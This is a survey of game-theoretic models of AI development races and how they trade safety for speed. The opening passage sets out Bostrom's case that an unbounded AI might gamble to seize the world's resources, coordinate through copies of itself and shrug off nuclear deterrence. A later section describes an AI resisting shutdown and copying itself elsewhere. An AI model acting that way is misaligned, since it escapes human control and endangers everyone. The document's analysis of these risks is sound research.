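In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives several reasons why a human group might pass up a chance to take over the world, and argues that they might not restrain an AI. People usually value extra resources less the more they already have, so a government comfortable with its share has little reason to risk everything for the rest. An AI might instead value every additional unit equally. Such an AI, if it controlled 1 per cent of the world's resources, would accept any gamble with more than a 1 per cent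 chance of winning them all, even if losing meant ending up with nothing. People also follow moral rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefit, while an AI might choose whatever best served its goal.

Human plotters also need other people, who may refuse orders or warn the victims, whereas an AI could rely on copies of itself that shared its aims. A superintelligent AI might also be more certain of the outcome and have easier ways to win. These reasons apply to an AI that pursues its own goal without limit. An AI that reliably obeyed its owners would be as cautious or reckless as they were.

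Nuclear retaliation might also deter an AI less than it deters a government. A threat to destroy cities would not deter an AI that did not care about people, as long as its copies would survive. But it would still need chips, electricity and people or robots to maintain them, and until it could protect those, a nuclear war could destroy it too.

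## How racing lowers safety in three formal models

The fifth premise of the argument for racing fails if developers in a hurry skip the work that keeps a dangerous technology under control. Game theorists have built models of how much safety competitors would give up. The solution to each model is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

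### Safety as the price of speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

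A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Teams therefore do not care who wins when enmity is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, so *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. If *μ* is 0.1, a team can offset any shortage of capability by giving up a tenth of its safety. If *μ* is 10, most differences in capability are too large to overcome even by abandoning every precaution.

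The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research at the time, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All *n* teams then choose the same safety. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning gives it *s* on average and letting a rival win gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so the extra wins are worth *se* each. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1 in *n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

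*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

Here and in the next two formulas, safety is 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. A highly capable team will probably win anyway, so it has less reason to take risks. If every team takes precautions in proportion to its capability, with *s* = *kx*, its score is (1 − *k*)*x*. Cutting safety by *ε* then lets it overtake rivals with up to *ε*/(1 − *k*) more capability. Balancing the gain against the cost gives *ke*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*, and therefore

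*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).

When all capabilities are public, only the two most capable teams matter. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* minus the leader's lead in capability. It would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − lead, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − lead is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* is greater than lead/*e*. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so

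*s* = lead/*e*.

With two teams and *μ* = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The better of two random teams has an average capability of two-thirds. If enmity is 1 and information is private, that team chooses a safety level of half its capability, or one-third on average. If information is public instead, its safety level equals its lead, which also averages one-third.

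In all three cases the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team chose complete safety, so cutting safety only adds danger. At an enmity of 1 with no information, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both chose complete safety. Neither team can raise its payoff by changing its safety level alone. A team that chose complete safety while its rival stayed at one-half would win only one race in eight, for a payoff of 0.125.

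### Enmity, information and the number of teams

In this model, lowering enmity or raising *μ* never increases the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that groups could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging their projects or agreeing on common aims. They see less scope for changing *μ* because it depends mostly on the technology, though researchers could favour approaches in which skimping on safety adds little speed.

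Their more surprising finding is that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. On average, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability are never more reckless than teams that know more. At an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, two teams that know neither capability both choose complete safety. If each learns only its own capability, the risk of disaster rises to 56 per cent.

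Letting the teams learn about each other can then raise or lower the risk, depending on how much they dislike losing and how much capability matters. In the table, public information is safer than private information at an enmity of 0.5 and equally risky at 1. If *μ* rises from 1 to 4 at an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 67 to 8 per cent with private information, but only to 23 per cent with public information. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team can win only if all its rivals are weak too. Two strong teams will also take large risks if they know they are close in capability, which happens much more often than every team being weak.

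Extra teams usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the risks become 60, 72 and 67 per cent. The exception occurs under private information when capability matters a lot, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. At *μ* = 5 and the same enmity, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 to about 1 per cent.

Later models give conflicting results on whether adding competitors makes a race more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that each laboratory races harder as more join. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that splitting an industry among more firms raises the risk. But in a model by Polborn (2025), the danger came from having at least two competitors, and further ones made everyone less reckless.

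### How a lead buys safety

In the formula for public information, a larger lead allows more safety, which is the clearest reason to want one. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.1, which leaves a 90 per cent risk of disaster. A lead of 0.5 cuts the risk to 50 per cent. The same lead allows more safety when the rivals are less hostile. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety.

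The leader gets this safety by slowing down until the follower is almost willing to overtake it, so it finishes only just ahead. A leader that wanted to be safe and still finish far ahead would need a larger lead than the formula suggests.

By this logic, the narrow gaps between American AI companies are more dangerous than the wider gap between American and Chinese developers. But enmity is probably greater between the two countries than between the companies, and with greater enmity, a lead of the same size provides less safety.

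The formula also doesn't prove that anyone should race to gain a lead. Armstrong and colleagues take capabilities as given, so their model leaves out the effort of getting ahead. If every team invested heavily to get ahead, they might end up as close together as before.

### When the better competitor can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Research is seldom that predictable, because a weaker competitor can get lucky or choose a better approach. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore gives the weaker competitor some chance of winning.

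Their model has two states, and a state's performance is again its capability minus its safety. If one state's performance is *k* higher than the other's, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at *m* = 1, 65 per cent at *m* = 6 and 88 per cent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher performance becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model. Decisiveness describes only how the race picks a winner. How much the winner gains over the loser is part of enmity.

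Decisiveness matters most when two states know they are exactly equal. A small cut in safety, *ε*, then raises a state's chance of winning by *mε*/4. Each extra win is worth *se*, as before, but the cut also lowers the state's expected payoff by *ε*/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = 2/(*me*), so doubling the decisiveness of the race halves the safety of both states. The next table gives the model's solutions for public information and an enmity of 0.9.

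| Decisiveness | Risk of disaster if the states are equal | Risk if one leads by 0.5 in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 17% |
| 6 | 63% | 46% |
| 20 | 89% | 54% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 44% |

A lead still improves safety when luck plays a part, but by much less at low decisiveness, where the states are fairly careful anyway. In the right-hand column, the risk is slightly higher at a decisiveness of 20 than when the leader is certain to win. At 20, the follower still wins about one race in ten and takes far fewer precautions than the leader.

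Learning each other's capabilities can make states more or less careful, depending on how close they are. If they are far apart, the follower has little to gain by reducing safety, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. States that find they are close cut safety sharply to get ahead. This second effect is strongest in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. If luck matters more, the same cut improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so close rivals become much more careful.

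States that know only their own capability respond less to a fall in decisiveness. They are already unsure whether a small cut in safety would let them overtake a rival, so adding some luck to the race hardly changes their calculation. As decisiveness falls, public information therefore changes from more dangerous than private information to safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6. The extra danger of public information also fades when decisiveness is extremely high. With the same values, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49 per cent with either public or private information.

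Governments should therefore want to know more about each other's progress while a technology is young and luck matters a lot, but may have reason to prefer secrecy near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this change with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb would take, and the United States was soon spending heavily to build one.

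Their other historical cases fit the model more loosely. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, the United States, which now knew that it was only slightly behind, hurried to launch its own. In the missile race, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. American officials learned the truth in 1961, when the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Both cases show that beliefs about a rival can speed up a race, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because a country can move quickly without skipping precautions.

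### What makes losing worse

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, enmity can be high because the rivals are hostile or because the winner would gain great power over the loser. The researchers doubt that the United States would have taken the same risks to get the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They also expect even bitter rivals to take few risks to develop a new fighter jet, since coming second would do them little harm.

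The more power a lead would give the winner, the worse it is to lose, and the more safety both sides give up to avoid losing. This creates a conflict within the argument for racing, because persuading governments that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage also raises the enmity between them, even if they felt no special hostility before.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's precautions count, since the runner-up may test its own version of the technology and each test could go wrong. Safety then becomes a shared good, and each state provides less of it because part of the benefit goes to its rival. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, safety is 45 per cent lower when neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, unless both would otherwise have reached the maximum of 1.

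Recklessness can also spread between states. A state that cares less about avoiding a disaster takes fewer precautions, and its rival responds by taking fewer too, so a cautious government may take more risks when its rival is careless.

### When a follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that repeatedly decide whether to use a technology now or wait until they understand it better. In the models above, each competitor chooses its level of safety only once.

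Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can use any version of the technology up to its own level. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but a state understands its most advanced version least, so that version is the most likely to cause a disaster. But a state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1.

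Suppose the leader is at level 2, the follower is at level 1, and the follower will certainly lose if it waits. If it uses its technology now, it has a chance *w* of winning and a chance *d* of causing a disaster. Winning would save it a loss of *e*, and a disaster would leave it 1 − *e* worse off than losing. It should gamble if

*we* > *d*(1 − *e*).

In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the follower's attempt has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and less than a 4 per cent chance of winning. If the chance of winning is 3 per cent, the follower still prefers to make the attempt whenever enmity is above 0.79, because it then sees losing as nearly as bad as a disaster.

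In the full game, the follower can also hope to catch up, and it must consider that the leader might cause a disaster first. Learning is slow in this example, with a 1 per cent chance of moving up a level each period. Solving the game at an enmity of 0.95 gives about a 41 per cent chance of disaster if one state starts behind, but only about 7 per cent if both start at level 2. A state that has caught up understands the technology much better, so the risk of each attempt to use the same modest version falls from 11 per cent to 1 per cent.

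Catching up can also make a race more dangerous. When enmity is moderate, or when the follower's technology is too weak to offer much hope, the follower doesn't use the technology while it is behind. If it draws level, it starts to, and two states are taking risks instead of one. The added risk can be small, because a second user also ends the race sooner. In the same example at an enmity of 0.5, the total risk is about 7 per cent whether the follower is behind or level. When enmity is below about 0.14, neither state uses the technology until someone has mastered it, and the risk is zero.

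The most dangerous follower is therefore one that is desperate to win and close enough to have some chance. A much weaker one would give up, and an equal one could compete more carefully. Stafford and colleagues note that third countries could in theory lower the risk by helping such a follower catch up or by helping the leader extend its lead. They would generally prefer to reduce the enmity, since helping the wrong side at the wrong time could raise the risk.

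Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took the player forward one and a half steps and earned the player more immediately, but it added to the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players chose unsafe moves more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. An opponent's unsafe move also nearly doubled the odds that a player would make one next.

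The evidence about falling behind is weak. The researchers had planned to test whether the level of risk and the players' attitudes to risk affected their choices, but neither prediction held up. Afterwards, they looked at position in the race, whose effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. In the experiment, setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in all three models a disaster hurts everyone.

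### Safer technology and bolder use

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. A technology that looks very dangerous may deter both states from using it, and a partial improvement in safety can remove this deterrent. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, a driver may go faster because the car has better brakes.

Stafford and colleagues illustrate the effect with a race in which enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the follower is at level 1. In every period, each has a one-in-four chance of learning more. Using a version one level below its knowledge carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. The table gives the solution for different risks of using the most advanced version. If there are several equilibria, it shows the safest, as Stafford and colleagues do.

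| Risk each time a state uses its most advanced version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the cautious version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the cautious version and the follower waits, but both use the advanced version if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their most advanced version at every stage | 17% |
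| 6% | Both use their most advanced version at every stage | 6% |

Research that lowered the risk of the advanced version from 22 to 16 per cent would more than quadruple the chance of disaster. Once both states use that version at every stage, further reductions in its risk make the race safer, but even at 6 per cent the race is more dangerous than it was at 22 per cent.

Safety research backfires only if it changes what the states do. If bitter rivals are already using the most dangerous version, making it safer reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing a small safety improvement until they can offer a large one, or make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major armed forces have avoided using for fear of terrible mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability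 might persuade governments to deploy them while the risk was still substantial.

This advice would be hard to follow because nobody can measure where a real technology belongs in the table. The model assumes states know the exact risk of each version. Real governments might overestimate an improvement, which would make the problem worse, or hold back for reasons the model leaves out, such as law and public opinion.

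### Why the models disagree about leads

The models reach different conclusions about leads mainly because of who can cause a disaster.

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Stafford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Any number | Two | Two, or more in an extension |
| Who wins | The highest score, with certainty | Probably the better performer | Depends on the versions used, and on luck |
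| What they choose | One level of safety | One level of safety | In each period, whether to use the technology and which version |
| Who can cause a disaster | The winner | The winner, or both in an extension | Either state |
| What they know about rivals | Nothing or everything | Nothing or everything | Everything |
| Effect of a larger known lead | Safer | Safer | Safer or more dangerous, depending on enmity and the follower's capability |

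In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower cannot hurt anyone unless it wins. Once it is too far behind to win, its recklessness is harmless and the leader can be careful without losing the race. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower can try a dangerous technology at any time, so a careful leader does not protect the world from it. A lead therefore improves safety only to the extent that the outcome depends on the leader's precautions. For AI, that depends on whether a follower's weaker system could cause a disaster. If only the most capable system is dangerous, the leader's caution is nearly all that matters. If systems become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, a follower reaches that level a few months later, and a larger lead only delays when it does.

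The first two models also assume that speed trades off directly against safety, so every precaution slows a developer down. Some precautions do, such as delaying a release for tests, but others improve the product, because customers want an AI system that reliably follows instructions. If much safety work also improves the product, these two models exaggerate how much a race would reduce safety. All three models understate the reduction if developers do not realise how dangerous their technology is, because the models assume that competitors know what they are risking.

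None of the models covers a competitor that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, because enmity never goes above 1. Armstrong and colleagues exclude such teams deliberately. A government that expected its rival to destroy it might have that preference, and would then have no reason to take precautions that lowered its chance of winning.

Competitors in the first two models also have no time to react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contrasts these one-time choices with a race in which two firms can speed up or slow down at any moment. In that race, both firms find it harder to hold back when capabilities are hidden, because one can build a larger lead before the other notices. This weakens Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that ignorance is safest. Teams that know nothing may be less tempted to cut corners in a single race, but they also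 cannot tell whether a rival that promised to slow down has done so.

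## What the prize is worth when the winner may lose control

The fourth premise of the argument for racing is that the winner controls what it built. A firm that fails in an ordinary market hurts mainly itself, and General Electric lost nothing when EMI stopped making scanners. If a developer loses control of a superintelligent AI, its rivals suffer too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain that such an AI could harm people without being hostile, by using resources they need. Its makers could not count on switching it off, because staying on would help it reach almost any goal and it could copy itself onto other computers.

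Nobody knows how likely this is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Opinions are weak evidence about a technology that does not exist yet, but they give a rough idea of the risk a developer would have to weigh against the prize.

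### One risk and two kinds of rival

A worked example shows how the shared risk affects the decision to race. Two parties can each launch a superintelligent AI. A launch is safe with probability *s*. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the rival, where *e* is enmity. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to everyone. If both parties hold back, each gets *h*. In this example, a catastrophe can be much worse than total defeat, whereas the race models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues counted both as 0.

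Suppose the rival will certainly launch if this party does not, and the rival's AI is just as likely to be safe. Launching first is worth *s* − (1 − *s*)*C*, and letting the rival launch is worth *s*(1 − *e*) − (1 − *s*)*C*. The difference is *se*, which does not depend on *C*, so launching first is better however large the cost of a catastrophe is.

Now suppose the rival would hold back too. Launching then pays only if it is worth more than *h*, which requires

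*s* > (*h* + *C*)/(1 + *C*).

If *h* is 0.5, the launch must have a 75 per cent chance of being safe when *C* is 1, and about a 95 per cent chance when *C* is 10. A developer that puts the chance of a safe launch at 90 per cent should therefore launch if *C* is 1 and wait if *C* is 10.

Real governments are unsure what their rivals will do. Let *q* be the chance that the rival launches if this party waits. Launching first is better if

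*qse* > (1 − *q*)(*h* − *s* + (1 − *s*)*C*).

The left side is the expected gain from beating a rival that would have launched. The right side is the expected loss from launching when the rival would have held back. The table gives the value of *q* above which a party should launch first, assuming *s* is 85 per cent and *h* is 0.5.

| Cost of a catastrophe, *C* | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
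| 1 | Launch whatever the rival does | Launch whatever the rival does |
| 3 | 19% | 11% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% |

The severity of a catastrophe matters again if there is some chance that the rival would hold back. When *C* is 100, a party should try to launch first only if it is almost certain that its rival will launch. But if both parties believe this about each other, both will try to launch first, and both beliefs will prove correct.

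### A race that no catastrophe deters

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts by assuming that a rival is sure to launch. Two players are waiting for the right moment to deploy AGI, whose economic value *V* changes unpredictably over time. Deployment costs *I*, and the AGI works as intended with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it works, the player that deployed it gets all of *V*, but if it fails, each player loses *D*.

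The player that deploys first can expect *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the other can expect −(1 − *π*)*D*. Going first is better when *πV* exceeds *I*. *D* drops out of the comparison because it lowers both players' expected payoffs by the same amount. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

For example, if *I* is 1, *π* is 50 per cent and *D* is 10, the players prefer to go first once the AGI is worth more than 2, but deploying it has a positive expected value only above 12. Tan calls the range from 2 to 12 the "suicide region", because a player there deploys the AGI even though it expects a loss. Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 22 but leaves the lower one at 2, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without making the players more cautious.

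Under nuclear deterrence, a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so more destructive weapons make striking less attractive. Waiting offers no such protection in Tan's race. Tan concludes that even a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by frightening people, since it would only raise their estimate of *D*. Such a disaster would help if it led governments to change the payoffs.

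One such change is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 45 per cent of the AGI's value would delay deployment until the benefits outweighed both players' expected losses. Another is to make the first player post a large deposit before deployment. Tan calculates that it should be 2*D*, which is more than anyone could pay if *D* is the loss from global ruin. That calculation assumes the player loses the deposit only if the AGI fails, but Tan proposes that anyone who deploys without a safety certificate should always forfeit it. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of *D* would be enough in the example.

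The model's weakest assumption is that if one player waits, the other deploys at once and just as unsafely. Under Tan's payoffs, the other player has no reason to do so. If the AGI is worth 5 in the example, the first player can expect −3.5 and the second −5, while both get 0 if neither deploys. The suicide region is therefore dangerous only when each player expects the other to deploy. A player that expected its rival to wait would wait too, and the extra time would make the AGI safer.

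Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. In an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, players chose whether to enter the race before it began, and mutual restraint was stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeded the first-mover advantage.

### When a pause serves a country's own interest

In a model by Roussel and colleagues, two countries each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. One that pauses takes every precaution and avoids that risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a country that keeps control is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, everyone suffers a loss of *C*. The result also depends on how far ahead one country is and on *σ*, the uncertainty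 about what building superintelligence requires. A higher *σ* gives the weaker country a better chance of winning and makes speed less decisive.

Their formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Above the lower one, a country prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race with *σ* at 0.1, the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. The table applies the formulas to other cases.

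| Situation | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| The same, but the loser keeps something (*W* = 0.7) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| The same as the first row, but with more uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| The same as the first row, but one country has a 73% chance of winning if both make the same choice | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |

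In the middle column, each country does best by matching its rival. A country does not need to be very confident that its rival will pause in order to pause itself. If the countries are equal and *C* is 5, pausing is better as long as there is at least a 20 per cent chance that the rival will pause too.

A modest lead has two opposite effects. The follower is more tempted to race because it would probably lose a careful contest, so a mutual pause requires a higher *C* than it does between equals. But the leader has enough of an advantage to pause whatever the follower does, and the follower's best response is then to pause too, so a race stops being stable at a much lower *C*. A larger lead creates a new danger, that the leader pauses while the follower races. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, this happens when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6.

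The model's strangest feature is that a mutual pause is perfectly safe, yet one country still wins. Such a pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium, in which nobody would build superintelligence or win. The assumption of perfect safety matters less, because if a pause left a 5 per cent risk, the lower threshold for equal countries would rise only from 1.6 to about 2. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that the countries in the model choose once and cannot respond to each other, which is a limitation.

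They think governments may be approaching the range where a pause makes sense, because concern about AI is growing. Their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls and international summits from 2023 to 2025. These show that people worry about the risk, but a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic AI and still value victory more than safety. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

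### Slowing down while watching a rival

Company leaders have also said that their choices depend on what others do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In September, Amodei publicly called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up.

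In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published that same month, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment would do this voluntarily. Safety research advances more slowly than the firms can, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a constant danger of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

The main result compares this danger with the profits the firms would give up by slowing down. Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, each loses half of its 10 per cent net growth, or 5 per cent a year. If only one slows, it loses half of the 20 per cent, or 10 per cent a year. These two losses are the thresholds if the danger is the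 same at any distance ahead of safety research.

- If the risk of disaster is below 5 per cent a year, the firms race.
- Between 5 and 10 per cent, they may either race or slow down together, depending on what each expects.
- Above 10 per cent, it no longer makes sense to race for ever, even against a rival that does.

Firms give up less by slowing down when safety research is faster. If safety research advanced at three-quarters of the firms' top speed, the thresholds would be 2.5 and 5 per cent.

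The leader gives up its lead when it cooperates. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader keeps pace with safety research or stops altogether. The two then advance together. If safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, because the wait would be long and its existing systems would remain dangerous throughout.

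Secrecy matters most when the risk lies between the thresholds, because cooperation then survives only if each firm discovers soon enough that the other has sped up. Above the upper threshold, cooperation can survive however long that discovery takes.

The least plausible assumption is that safety research advances at a fixed speed that everyone can see and nobody can change. A race might pull researchers away from safety, which would raise both thresholds and make cooperation harder to restore. The assumption that firms care only about lost profits biases the model in the opposite direction, because executives who also cared about their own lives would slow down at lower levels of risk.

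### How much trust a halt requires

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop development but cannot restart it. In their model, the danger comes only from further development, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, neither continues forever, because a firm that stops knows its rival will then prefer to stop too.

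The firms may still stop very late. With the values in one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival had made no progress would stop when the total chance of disaster reached 44 per cent, while two active competitors can go on until it reaches 78 per cent. Competition explains only the difference between these figures. Both are high because the firms keep going as long as the next step raises profits proportionately faster than it raises the risk of losing them.

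If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. A firm that stops falls behind and still faces the risk created by a rival that doesn't yet know about the halt. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster if each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic that never stops. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms very probably stop.

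Better monitoring does not always help firms stop. A firm that will hear quickly about its rival's halt loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. With moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can therefore prevent an early halt that slower detection would have allowed, though very fast detection makes an early halt possible again.

### The Manhattan Trap

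Those who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts these assumptions but argues that they are reasons not to race.

The first assumption makes a loss of control both worse and more likely. A system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. Losing control is more likely because the system would have to surpass every other advanced AI and any coalition against it, which probably requires extremely rapid progress. Control methods that worked on one version might fail on a far more capable version soon afterwards, leaving developers little time to invent new ones.

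Under the same assumption, rivals that cannot steal the project's results have a reason to attack it before it is finished. They might hold off if they thought they could still win, but that would require a close race, which would leave the leader no time to spare for safety. Finally, the few people who controlled the system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so a country that raced to protect its democracy could lose it to a coup.

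Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with a payoff of 10 to each country if both hold back, 2 to a country that races alone, 1 to each if both race, and 0 to a country that holds back alone. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine. The threshold is this low because the payoff from mutual restraint is so high. If that payoff were only 3, the chance would have to be better than even.

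They also describe a case in which a government concerned only with survival would build superintelligence anyway. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. It considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, so it prefers the 10 per cent risk.

The result depends on treating catastrophe and domination as equally bad. If China would also lose control one time in ten, the 20 per cent consists of a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe and an 18 per cent chance of domination. The United States should then wait if it considers catastrophe more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar choice when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He preferred slavery under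 the Nazis to "the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind".

The trap applies only to people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage. Someone who expects a large but ordinary advantage can reject much of the argument, but also has a weaker reason to race. A government can also accept every danger on the list and still race because it is convinced that its rival will.

### Whether China would hold back

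The best American policy therefore depends heavily on what China intends. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker control of technology than during the nuclear arms race, and no obvious sign in what Chinese leaders say or do in public that they are trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation.

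There is some evidence that China is racing. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan does not show what the Chinese government would do if the United States held back. But a secret government project would leave few public traces, so the lack of open racing by the government is only moderate evidence of restraint.

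China must make the same judgement about the United States, where the public evidence points more clearly towards racing. President Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the country will stay ahead. But American policy has been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which a country set on winning at all costs would be unlikely to do.

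They think China may feel forced to race if Americans keep calling the competition a race. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already argued in 2025 that racing to AGI is generally in no one's self-interest, so the two papers are not independent.

### The case for a careful leader

Supporters of racing can answer that a careful developer should try to win because a careless one otherwise might. If the party's own launch is safe with probability *s*₁ and the rival's with probability *s*₂, and the rival will launch anyway, going first is better by

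*s*₁ − *s*₂(1 − *e*) + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)*C*.

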